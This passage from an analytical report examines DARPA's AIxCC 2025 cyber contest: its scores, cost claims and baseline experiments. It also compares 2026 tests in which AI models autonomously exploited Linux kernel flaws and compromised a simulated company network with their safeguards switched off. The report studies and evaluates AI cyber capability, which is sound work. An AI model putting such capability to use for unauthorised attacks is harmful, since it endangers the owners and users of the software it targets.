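|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 393.2 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
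| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 220.0 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 227.0 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 167.2 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 136.0 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 105.4 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits for both proofs and patches, and led by 7.0 points before penalties. But only 20 of its 63 counted patches and 34 of its 55 counted proofs were right, compared with 19 of 24 and 28 of 31 for Trail of Bits. The accuracy multiplier reduced Theori's points by 7.2%. It finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million less.

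Across the whole contest, 44% of Theori's submissions were right. Applying the multiplier to that overall rate would have removed about 9.5% of its points, but the actual loss was smaller because the multiplier applied to each challenge separately.

Team Atlanta's lead of 173 points over Trail of Bits came mostly from patches and bundles, which contributed about 70 points each. Better patches also made bundles worth more. The finalists rarely failed at bundling itself. Of their 99 scored bundles, 91 were correct, and bad patches caused seven of the eight failures. Fuzzing Brain had five of the failures, and its Java bundles earned a total of −1.1 points.

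42-b3yond-6ug had 41 correct proofs, only two fewer than Team Atlanta. But the bug in its submission code left it with three correct patches, and because of the weighting, it finished sixth.

### Comparison with the semifinal

The systems found 37% of the flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final, which DARPA presented as evidence of how far the technology had advanced in a year. But much more than the systems changed between the two rounds. The table's details on the semifinal's time limit, budget and lack of rehearsals come from *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), an account by a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, who gives the time limit from memory.

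| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch, according to DARPA | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Time per challenge | 4 hours | 6 or 12 hours |
| Budget per team | Hundreds of times smaller | $135,000 |
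| Rehearsals | None | 3 |
| Software | 5 projects, including the Linux kernel | 24 repositories in the OSS-Fuzz format, without the kernel |

Most of these changes made the final easier. The Linux kernel was probably the hardest target in the semifinal, where only 42-b3yond-6ug found a flaw in it. In the final, nearly half the planted flaws were in delta scans, which narrowed the search. Teams also no longer needed their own proof of a flaw to patch it.

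Teams could rehearse for the final but not for the semifinal, and this also affected the results. In the semifinal, 42-b3yond-6ug scored nothing on one or two projects because the projects failed to build in ways the team had never tested. In the first rehearsal for the final, its main fuzzers stopped halfway through because their collection of inputs had grown too large to compress and unpack in time, a problem the team could fix before the scored round. With rehearsals, the semifinal systems might have found considerably more than 22 flaws without being any better at analysing code.

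Two differences, however, favored the semifinal. Its total combined the results of nearly 40 systems, which had more chances to find each flaw than the final's seven. The final also tested patches more strictly, against proofs from every team.

The systems surely improved, because the teams had another year to develop them and several of the models they used most, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, came out after the semifinal. But nobody ran the 2024 systems on the 2025 challenges, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from better systems.

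The systems improved most clearly on Java. DARPA reported that only four of the 15 flaws patched in the semifinal were in Java, but that success rates in the final were similar for C and Java. That may be true of patching, but the counts from Zhang and colleagues imply that the systems found at least 90% of the planted C flaws and at most 78% of the Java ones.

### What cost $152?

DARPA described $152 as the average cost "per competition task", which Carney's slides define as the cost of one successful proof, patch, SARIF verdict or bundle. It is not the cost of analysing one challenge, and a heading in Infosecurity Magazine's article wrongly calls it the cost per fix.

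The teams spent $359,000 in total, so at $152 per success they would have had about 2,360 successes. The figures from Zhang and colleagues add up to only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates: 203 proofs, 99 patches, 38 SARIF verdicts and 91 bundles. DARPA has not explained the other 1,900 or so.

The most likely explanation is that DARPA counted duplicate proofs. The count may include Lacrosse's 1,200 or more proofs of a single flaw, since DARPA gave the team a light-hearted award for a proof success rate above 95%. If so, about half of the "successes" came from one malfunctioning system. Each duplicate would have made the average cost look lower.

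Other ways of dividing the same $359,000 give much higher figures.

| Unit | Number | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Successes implied by DARPA's figure | About 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions without duplicates | About 430 | $830 |
| One team's work on one scored challenge | 336 | $1,070 |
| Correct patches, counting each team's separately | 99 | $3,600 |
| Distinct planted flaws found | 54 | $6,600 |
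| Distinct planted flaws patched | 43 | $8,300 |

The last two rows come closest to what a maintainer would want to know, but they overstate the cost of using one system. All seven teams worked on the same code, and most of their spending went on finding flaws that another team also found. The two rows also attribute all the spending to the planted flaws, although the same money paid for finding the zero-days.

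Calculating the cost for each team avoids the first problem. Multiplying a team's submissions by the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report gives its number of correct proofs and patches. For Trail of Bits, this gives 28 proofs and 19 patches, which matches what the team announced.

| Team | Total spending | Spending on language models | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending per proof | Spending per patch |
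|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $29,400 | 43 | 31 | $2,400 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $21,100 | 28 | 19 | $1,400 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $11,500 | 34 | 20 | $940 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | $12,200 | 28 | 14 | $2,700 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | $2,900 | 28 | 11 | $2,100 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | $1,100 | 41 | 3 | $970 | $13,300 |
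| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

The last two columns each divide a team's whole bill, so adding them together would count the same spending twice. Theori was the cheapest on both measures, and DARPA gave it an award for spending the least per patched flaw. A realistic price for one of the better systems was therefore about $1,600 to $3,300 per flaw found and patched, at least ten times the advertised figure. That is still cheap if the alternative is weeks of a specialist's time.

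Language models accounted for only $82,000 of the total, at about four cents per request. Most of the rest paid for the cloud computers that ran the fuzzers and test builds. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this is weak evidence that the spending raised their scores, since a system that broke down early stopped both spending and scoring.

These figures exclude development costs. The seven finalists had received $14 million in semifinal prizes to improve their systems, about 39 times what they spent in the scored round. They had also received cloud credits for testing. The projects came with working harnesses, which an owner might otherwise have to pay for, and the organisers paid to check the results.

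### The comparison with bug bounties

DARPA contrasted the $152 with *bug bounties*, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. *BountyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents based on real software, includes 40 flaws that earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. Some bounties are smaller than $152, and most of the contest's figures per flaw fall well within the *BountyBench* range.

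The comparison has a more basic problem, because a contest success need not meet the standard for a bounty. A company normally pays a bounty once, to the first person who reports a real flaw that it did not know about and considers a security risk. A contest success could be a proof of a planted flaw, a correct verdict on someone else's warning, or probably one of many duplicate reports of the same crash.

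Zero-days are the fairer comparison. Dividing the entire $359,000 among them gives about $20,000 each for DARPA's count of 18, or $14,000 each for the later count of 25. Those figures are too high, because much of the work went into planted flaws. But many of these zero-days would have earned little or nothing from a bounty programme, and POI's maintainers would have rejected reports that showed only an exception. The contest data do not show whether the systems could find bounty-worthy flaws more cheaply than people do.

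A bounty also understates the cost of finding and fixing a vulnerability. It excludes the time of people who searched and found nothing, and it usually pays for a report but not a repair. The contest's spending covers failed searches and patches too, a point in the systems' favour that DARPA left out of its comparison.

### The 45-minute patch

DARPA said that teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, but did not say what starting point it measured from. On the September podcast, Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office responsible for AIxCC, first called this the time to find a vulnerability, then corrected herself and called it the time to patch one.

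The scores provide a rough check on how quickly the finalists submitted patches, because a patch's value fell steadily from 6 points to 3 over a challenge. Before penalties, the finalists earned 534 points for 99 correct patches, or about 5.4 points per patch. A patch was worth that much a fifth of the way through a challenge, which is 72 minutes into a six-hour delta scan or 144 minutes into a twelve-hour full scan.

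So 45 minutes is too short to be the average time from the start of a challenge to a correct patch. Shellphish held back every patch for at least an hour. DARPA may have measured from when a system proved the flaw existed, or included patches that turned out to be wrong. If it measured from the proof, the figure leaves out the time spent finding the flaw, which is often the slowest part.

Any such average also excludes the 20 planted flaws that nobody patched, and the deadline meant that no successful patch could take longer than 12 hours. The drop from two hours in the semifinal is hard to interpret because the time limits and the flaws were different.

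At the press conference, Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H said that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Much of that delay comes after a repair exists, because a hospital has to learn of the new version, check that it works with its medical devices, and find a time to install it. A system that writes the repair in 45 minutes shortens only the time before the repair exists.

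## How far the results measure autonomous hacking ability

A system's contest score depends on its ability to find and fix flaws, but also on its reliability, its team's strategy and luck. Successes are therefore stronger evidence than failures. A system that crashed curl must have been able to do so, but one that submitted nothing may just have broken down. Zhang and colleagues read the AIxCC scores this way, treating a high score as evidence that a team's design worked. They could not tell whether a low score came from a lack of ability, an outage or a choice of strategy.

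| Influence on the score | Example from 2016 | Example from 2025 | How to separate it from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Mayhem stalled in the second half | Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining points partway through | Repeat the test on working equipment and keep full logs |
| Strategy | Mechanical Phish patched too many services | Theori lost second place through wrong submissions | Rescore the same submissions under other rules |
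| Luck | Identical programs received different availability scores | Unknown | Run the same system several times |
| Opponents | An attack earned points only if the rival had not blocked it | A rival's proof could expose a weak patch | Test every system against the same fixed set |

Strategy is the easiest of these to remove, because anyone with the submissions can recalculate the scores. Team Shellphish did this for 2016 and found that Mechanical Phish would have won with better-timed patches. The 2016 totals are a poor guide to ability, since a machine that did nothing would have finished about third.

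The component scores are usually more informative than the total. In 2025 Theori finished third overall but earned the most points for proofs in Java, 31.6 against 27.0 for Team Atlanta. Theori's system may have been better at Java, or it may have led only because Team Atlanta's system did no visible work on the two POI challenges, which contained seven of the 23 Java flaws.

### One scored run per system

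Each system had one scored run. Fuzzers make random choices, and a language model can produce different output from the same prompt. A second run would therefore have given somewhat different results, though nobody knows how different.

A single run can be misleading, as a later test shows. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. AISI reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, so a test with only one attempt would probably have ended in failure.

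One success is also weak evidence of a reliable skill, because a system that usually fails could still have a 5% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are much more convincing, because a system would need a success rate of about 78% to have even a 5% chance of that result.

Some of this luck averages out over 63 flaws, so a few lucky guesses cannot explain Team Atlanta's lead of 173 points. But only 8.7 points separated second and third place. A system could earn up to 12 points for proving, patching and bundling a single flaw, so one more flaw could have reversed their order. Outages don't average out, because one full disk can make a system miss every later flaw.

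### The baseline experiment

The contest logs did not show why a system had missed a flaw, so Zhang and colleagues ran laboratory tests of basic methods on all 63 flaws to establish which ones a competent system should have been able to solve.

For finding flaws, they used ordinary fuzzers running in parallel, which every finalist had. For patching, they used the agents MultiRetrieval and Claude Code.

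| | Parallel fuzzing | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an input that triggers the flaw | Patch the flaw | Patch the flaw |
| Help provided | The harness that reaches the flaw, with its standard settings | A working proof and the crash report | A working proof and the crash report |
| Limit per run | 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness | Three patches per flaw | Three patches per flaw |
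| Runs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total cost | 8,906 CPU-hours | $222 of model use | $120 of model use |
| Flaws solved | 34 of 63 | 31 of 63 | 33 of 63 |

Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The patching figures count only patches that passed expert review, which took one person about a week per agent. Together the two agents fixed 36 flaws.

Between them, the finalists patched 16 flaws that neither agent could fix, but failed to patch nine that at least one agent fixed. Zhang and colleagues think those nine failures probably had little to do with ability, since most finalists had comparable patching agents. A system may never have found a proof of the flaw to start from, or may have had too many crashes waiting for repair.

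They conclude that a system that applied these basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. A rough calculation supports this. The finalists' correct patches earned an average of 5.2 points each after accuracy penalties, which is 87% of the maximum. At the same rate, proofs of the 34 flaws that fuzzing found would earn 59 points, and each correct patch would add 8.7 points, including the bonus for bundling it with its proof. The system would need 18 correct patches to pass Theori's 210.7 points. That seems achievable, given that the agents fixed 36 flaws, although fuzzing did not find all of those.

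The system would also have to be quick. If it correctly patched all 34 flaws but submitted everything at the last minute, it would earn only 204 points and finish fourth.

A team could score very well by solving many moderately easy problems without its system breaking down, so a place in the top three is not evidence that a system could solve hard ones. The finalists found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing did not, which is better evidence of advanced ability.

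### Limits of the experiment

The laboratory conditions were easier than the contest because Zhang and colleagues ran the fuzzers only on harnesses they knew could reach a flaw. Competing systems did not have this information, and the final had about 780 challenge-harness combinations. Fuzzing each one on 16 cores for six hours would take about 75,000 CPU-hours, roughly 25 times as much as an average laboratory run.

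A team could have afforded this, since its $85,000 budget for cloud computing works out at more than a dollar per CPU-hour, well above normal prices. It would have been harder to keep so many jobs running for six days, with Wireshark filling the disks, and to sort the results. The paper's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the word "reliably". The threshold for third place was also low because Trail of Bits and Theori had stopped gaining points.

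A flaw counted as solved if a method succeeded in any of the three runs. This is a sensible way to find out what a method can do, but it overstates what the method would achieve in one run, which is all a contest system had. If an agent fixes a flaw in 30% of runs, it has a 66% chance of fixing it at least once in three runs.

In other ways the experiment may understate the basic methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer fuzzing, another fuzzer or some teams' private collections of inputs might have found more flaws. They also did not run the finalists' systems with individual parts switched off, the most direct test of what each technique contributed. They considered this too expensive because the systems are large and use language models heavily.

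Most of the authors had a stake in the contest. Zhang and colleagues include six employees of Kudu Dynamics, which organised it, and members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse. The fuzzing setup and MultiRetrieval came from Team Atlanta's system, and members of that team helped review the patches. Team Atlanta also helped fund the research, as did ARPA-H, one of the contest's two sponsors.

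The finding that stability decided the contest favours Team Atlanta, whose system kept scoring throughout. But the authors also found that basic methods could solve about half the flaws, which makes everyone's results less impressive, including the winner's and the organisers'. This finding is more credible because they had no obvious reason to want it. They also sent drafts to all seven teams, and three confirmed the descriptions of their systems.

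### Parts of an attack that the contests left out

The contests covered only the first part of an attack. A criminal who wants to read a company's email, for example, has to find a flaw in the mail server, write an exploit that gets past the server's defences, and then look for passwords or other credentials that give access to more of the company's computers. Meanwhile, the company's security staff may notice and shut the attacker out.

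| Step | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the program | Supplied in compiled form | Supplied as source code |
| Finding a way to send it input | Network connection supplied | Harness supplied |
| Finding a flaw | Tested on small, invented services | Tested on real projects of up to 4.9 million lines |
| Writing a working exploit | Partly tested, against weak defences | Not tested |
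| Stealing credentials and moving to other computers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Avoiding detection | Not required, since failed attacks cost nothing | Not tested |

The two contests left out different things, so their combined results don't show that a machine could break into a real, defended server. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could require systems to write their own harnesses or attack each other's patches.

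Even a perfect score in either contest would not have shown that a system met OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, which describes the kind of attacker that people worry about. A model meets the definition if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal.

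### Whether the skills carry over to attack

Attackers and defenders both have to start by finding the flaw. An attacker would start writing an exploit from the same input that proves the flaw to a maintainer, and a patch reveals where the flaw was. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could adapt the finalists' designs to generate exploits.

The attacker's task is also easier in one respect, because an attacker may need only one flaw. A defender who patches 68% of the flaws in a mail server still leaves about a third of them open. An attacker also has little reason to care about duplicate reports or whether a repair changes the colours in an image. On this view, the 2025 scores understate how useful the systems would be for attack, because more than half of the points came from patches and bundles.

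There is also evidence that skill at exploiting vulnerabilities and skill at patching them improve together. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute its skill at exploitation to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made it better at patching.

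Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, and the research group Epoch AI points out that an attack needs both. In 2016, Mechanical Phish demonstrated exploits for far fewer flaws than it judged exploitable, although scheduling problems caused part of that gap.

In March 2026, Anthropic described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as still much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model succeeded in two of several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The 2025 finalists had only older models, so their success at finding flaws is very weak evidence that they could have written exploits for modern software.

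Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In another 29 attempts it gained control of a processor register, which is similar to what a Type 1 proof required in 2016. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into small building blocks for an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. The model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

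A system that is good at finding and patching flaws may be unable to exploit them, but Anthropic's models closed much of that gap within weeks. The argument that these skills carry over is therefore more useful as a warning about later models than for interpreting the 2025 scores.

### Comparing the contests with results from 2026

Three results from 2026 cover parts of an attack that the contests left out. They differ too much from the 2025 final, and from one another, for the numbers to be compared directly.

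| Test | Target | What counted as success | Who judged it | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC final, August 2025 | 24 open-source repositories, most with planted flaws | A reproducible crash or a working patch | The organisers | One per system |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 1,000 open-source repositories | A crash, graded by how much control it gave | Anthropic | One per entry point |
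| OpenAI's Linux pipeline, November 2026 | The Linux kernel | Full control of a computer from a limited account | OpenAI | One |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | A simulated company network | Compromise of the network | AISI | 12 for each of two models, one of them cut short |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects is the closest to AIxCC, because the 2025 AIxCC challenges also used software in the OSS-Fuzz format. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

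Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten programs. Under the AIxCC rules, a basic crash and a complete takeover would have been equally good proof of a flaw. The results would have shown that Mythos Preview found more flaws, but not the more important difference, which is how much further it could exploit them.

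Anthropic also used a much simpler system than most of the finalists. Shellphish's 2025 system, for example, had 53 components. Anthropic gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment, with a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and run experiments. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with the files it had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked whether each report was real and important. Some of the engineering that decided the 2025 contest may therefore matter less with stronger models. However, Zhang and colleagues argue that conventional tools remain useful for checking models, which still make things up and vary between runs.

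In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against using that figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

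People had a larger role in Anthropic's work than in AIxCC. Anthropic's researchers chose the software, and professional reviewers checked the most severe reports before they went to maintainers. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic also chose which findings to describe in detail, and it could not yet describe most findings because fewer than 1% had been fully patched. Readers can see where AIxCC's systems failed because the contest had a fixed set of flaws and a deadline, but they can't see this for Anthropic's model.

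#### OpenAI's Linux kernel pipeline

In the AIxCC semifinal, only one team found a flaw in the Linux kernel, and the final did not include the kernel. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system that searched the kernel without human help. It used a sequence of agents to look for flaws, confirm them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them and write patches. In one run, the system validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them, which cost $1.2 million in model use.

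In a 30-hour run reported in The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), the system reproduced 1,724 flaws and produced working exploits for 948, or 55%. Many of the other 776 might also have counted as successes under the 2025 rules, so the total may depend heavily on the standard used.

All 948 are *local privilege escalation* flaws, which let someone who can already run programs on a computer take full control of it. An outsider would first need another flaw, or a stolen password, to run programs there. Taking full control is still a much higher standard than causing a crash, and it is just as easy to check automatically.

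Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw. The better AIxCC systems spent $1,600 to $3,300 per flaw found and patched, without writing any exploits. But the contest figures include the cloud computers that ran the fuzzers and tests, which accounted for most of the spending, while OpenAI's figure covers only the use of its model. OpenAI also spent more than three times as much as all seven finalists together and used a model it had not released. Because of these differences, the two costs can't be used to measure the improvement, though its size is clear from the exploits.

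Patches are harder to assess than exploits, because running an exploit shows whether it works, while a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes a related project with AIxCC runner-up Trail of Bits, the company's engineers reviewed every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because the models also produced many false alarms. This suggests that autonomous attack is easier to demonstrate than autonomous defence, even when the same system attempts both.

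#### The simulated company network

AISI's tests cover the later steps of an attack. The 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed three times in April took place on a small, weakly defended network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder network, whose designers had strengthened its security and had not deliberately planted any way in. The models therefore had to find a route that the designers did not know about. In both DARPA contests, by contrast, the organisers had planted nearly all the scored flaws.

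GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI could set aside the interrupted run and use the other 11, whereas an AIxCC team whose system stopped had no other run to use.

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model completed the test in about five hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that the test network was not trivially easy. DARPA's contests had no comparable reference system.

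The test still differs from a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. AISI said its earlier networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms, among other things. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can discover and exploit a path through a network by itself, which is a narrower question than whether it could do so unnoticed. AISI still sees a rapid advance in cyber capability since April, and OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out the "Critical" level.

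Irregular, an outside company, also found a large improvement when it tested models on real software and hardware for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how well a model will do.

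## What happened to the systems, the code and the data

CGC left a nearly complete record of the game, and its winning machine became a commercial product. AIxCC made all seven finalist systems free to download, but a year after the final, its record of how they behaved was still unpublished.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge archive

MIT Lincoln Laboratory keeps the CGC material on a public website, where anyone may use it for research or to run a similar contest. The material from the qualifier includes all 131 programs, tests of their normal functions and the submissions of the top 13 teams. The material from the final includes a bundle of files for each round. The site also offers a visualisation tool called Haxxis. According to the laboratory, a user can pick one proof, one network filter and one patched program from the final and trace how they interacted. DARPA separately published sample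 programs, documentation, testing tools and its modified Linux kernel.

Programs with known flaws are useful for testing new tools because the tester knows what there is to find. In a 2016 test on 126 of the qualifier's programs, Driller, the crash-finding tool in Mechanical Phish, crashed 77, compared with 68 for fuzzing alone. The 2018 paper on T-Fuzz, a fuzzer that removes checks that block its progress, reported that it found flaws in 166 CGC programs, compared with 121 for Driller and 105 for AFL.

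These programs are unlike real ones because they are small, use no real protocols, and ran on a system with seven system calls. A technique that does well on them may matter much less elsewhere. Symbolic execution may be an example. It was central to the machines of 2016, but it contributed only 1.7% of the results of Atlantis, the 2025 winner, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This is at most weak evidence, because Atlantis is only one system and its language models could do some of the same work.

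### Mayhem and the US military

The Department of Defense bought Mayhem's technology about a year after the 2016 final. CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* describes a seven-figure contract to apply it to military systems, including Navy ships and aircraft.

In April 2020, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the company a larger contract. C4ISRNET (2020) reported a five-year award of $45 million, but ForAllSecure (2020) described it as worth "up to" that amount, so the military may have spent less. The users included two Air Force cyber units, the Navy's ship-systems command and an Army research centre, all of which had already worked with the company on prototypes.

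These customers also changed the product. In *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, ForAllSecure recalls learning from them to focus on finding vulnerabilities. They apparently needed this more than automatic repair, which DARPA had presented as a main aim of the contest. The contracts show that the military was willing to pay for Mayhem, but not how many flaws it found.

### Releasing the 2025 systems

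Kathleen Fisher explained on DARPA's podcast that AIxCC's finalists had to publish their systems to receive their prize money. Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits did so on 8 August 2025, the day of the results, and the other three had followed by late September. The organisers also released SHERPA, a tool that writes harnesses. The contest had left this task out by supplying harnesses with every scored challenge.

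The data took longer to release. On the day of the results, DARPA promised the challenges, telemetry and other data "in the coming weeks". AIxCC's slides at the ceremony gave October as the date, on condition that maintainers had first learned of the real flaws. The condition was sensible because the data could contain working proofs of unfixed flaws.

In October, curl's lead developer was still waiting for details of some teams' scans of curl, and complained on daniel.haxx.se that the public website gave only partial information about the challenges. By August 2026, AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* offered a challenge viewer, the scoring software and the interface that systems had used to submit their work, but it did not list the telemetry. Zhang and colleagues, who had full access to the competition data for their study, wrote in 2026 that DARPA had not yet officially released the data.

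Outside researchers can therefore read the code of a 2025 system but cannot easily investigate why it failed in the contest. They can replay every round of the 2016 contest, although the winning system is not available to download.

### Why small projects struggle to use them

A system can be hard to run even when its code is public. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines on Azure and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and it adds more machines as it runs. The environment it was written for no longer exists. Someone who maintains a mail server in their spare time would have to rebuild a large cloud installation before using Atlantis to scan any code.

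The running costs are also hard to control. Chin and colleagues warn that a single system can spend more than $1,000 an hour if nothing limits its budget. In the contest, each team wrote its own software to track spending, choose between models and test patches, so when a model provider changes its interface, somebody has to update each system separately. Slides for OpenSSF's talk *OSS-CRS* (2026) describe the released systems as "largely unmaintained".

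Trail of Bits, however, released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. Theori and Fuzzing Brain also produced standalone versions, and Shellphish wrote a guide to running its system locally. These efforts cast some doubt on the claim by Chin and colleagues that all seven systems remain largely unusable outside their original teams. Most of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which helped build Atlantis, and they made the claim while introducing their own solution to the problem. Their claim is most convincing for Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse, which had no local version.

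### How OSS-CRS works

OSS-CRS is a free framework for running parts of the AIxCC systems on an ordinary computer. It provides the services that every team had built separately, but does not look for flaws itself. This allows the analysis tools to be moved from one computer to another.

Suppose the mail server's maintainer has already set the project up for OSS-Fuzz. The maintainer writes one configuration file, which lists the systems to run and gives each one a number of processor cores, an amount of memory and a budget for language models. Three commands then do the work:

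1. `prepare` builds the analysis tools, which can be reused on other projects.
2. `build-target` compiles the mail server in the forms the tools need.
3. `run` starts the search for flaws and patches.

Each system runs in its own container, an isolated environment that cannot use another system's memory or cores. All requests to language models go through one gateway, which adds up the cost and refuses any request that would exceed the budget. The systems exchange inputs, proofs and patches through a shared folder, so one team's fuzzer can find the 200-byte name and another team's agent can write the length check without the two programs communicating directly. If one crashes, the other keeps working with the files already in the folder.

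To test a patch, OSS-CRS restores a saved copy of the compiled project and rebuilds only the parts that the patch affects. This shortens the rebuilding that delayed several systems in the contest. OSS-CRS then replays the proof and runs the project's tests.

Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis's three bug-finding systems to the new framework, taking between one and just over four working days for each. They left out some components, including symbolic execution. They ran the result on eight projects, using half of a computer with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory, for up to 24 hours and $50 of model use per project.

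The March 2026 paper reports ten previously unknown flaws, three of them of high severity. Maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six. The team later lowered its count to seven flaws in six projects, with one of high severity. On either count the models cost at most $400, compared with the $103,300 that Atlantis spent in the contest. That figure excludes the time people spent reviewing every patch before sending it to a maintainer.

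To use OSS-CRS, a project still needs at least one harness and a build process in the OSS-Fuzz format. The paper did not measure whether several systems working together find more bugs than a single system does. The team has since moved components from all seven finalists to the framework, which would make that test possible.

In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, adopted OSS-CRS as a project. The announcement, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026), said that people would continue to check reports and patches before maintainers received them, because Team Atlanta had found that 20 to 40% of patches that pass the automatic tests are wrong.

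### Telling maintainers about the zero-days

Many maintainers had reason to distrust another batch of machine-written reports. Chin and colleagues note that curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Developers of the video software FFmpeg had criticised Google for sending valid reports without patches.

OpenSSF therefore brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which chose the security firm Ada Logics to check each suspected zero-day. OSTIF, Ada Logics and the contest's organiser, Kudu Dynamics, contacted the maintainers privately with proofs and advice on repairs. In several cases they also sent a patch that one of the systems had written. They kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. The work began soon after the August 2025 final. When Zhang and colleagues described it in 2026, every flaw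 had been reported but the work was still going on.

It is not known how many of the reported flaws were fixed. Woeste, who works at OSTIF, gives no total but describes several outcomes. Some projects had fixed the flaw before the report arrived, probably because the AIxCC teams had already given them harnesses that exposed it. OSS-Fuzz had found one flaw earlier, but the project had not fixed it. Other reports described behaviour that the project did not consider a security problem. The contest's results list 11 or 12 zero-day patches, but that figure counts patches the systems wrote, whether or not a maintainer accepted them.

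Woeste suggests that future systems should first read a project's documentation to learn which kinds of flaw the project accepts as security bugs. That would have ruled out the exceptions in POI before anyone spent time on them.

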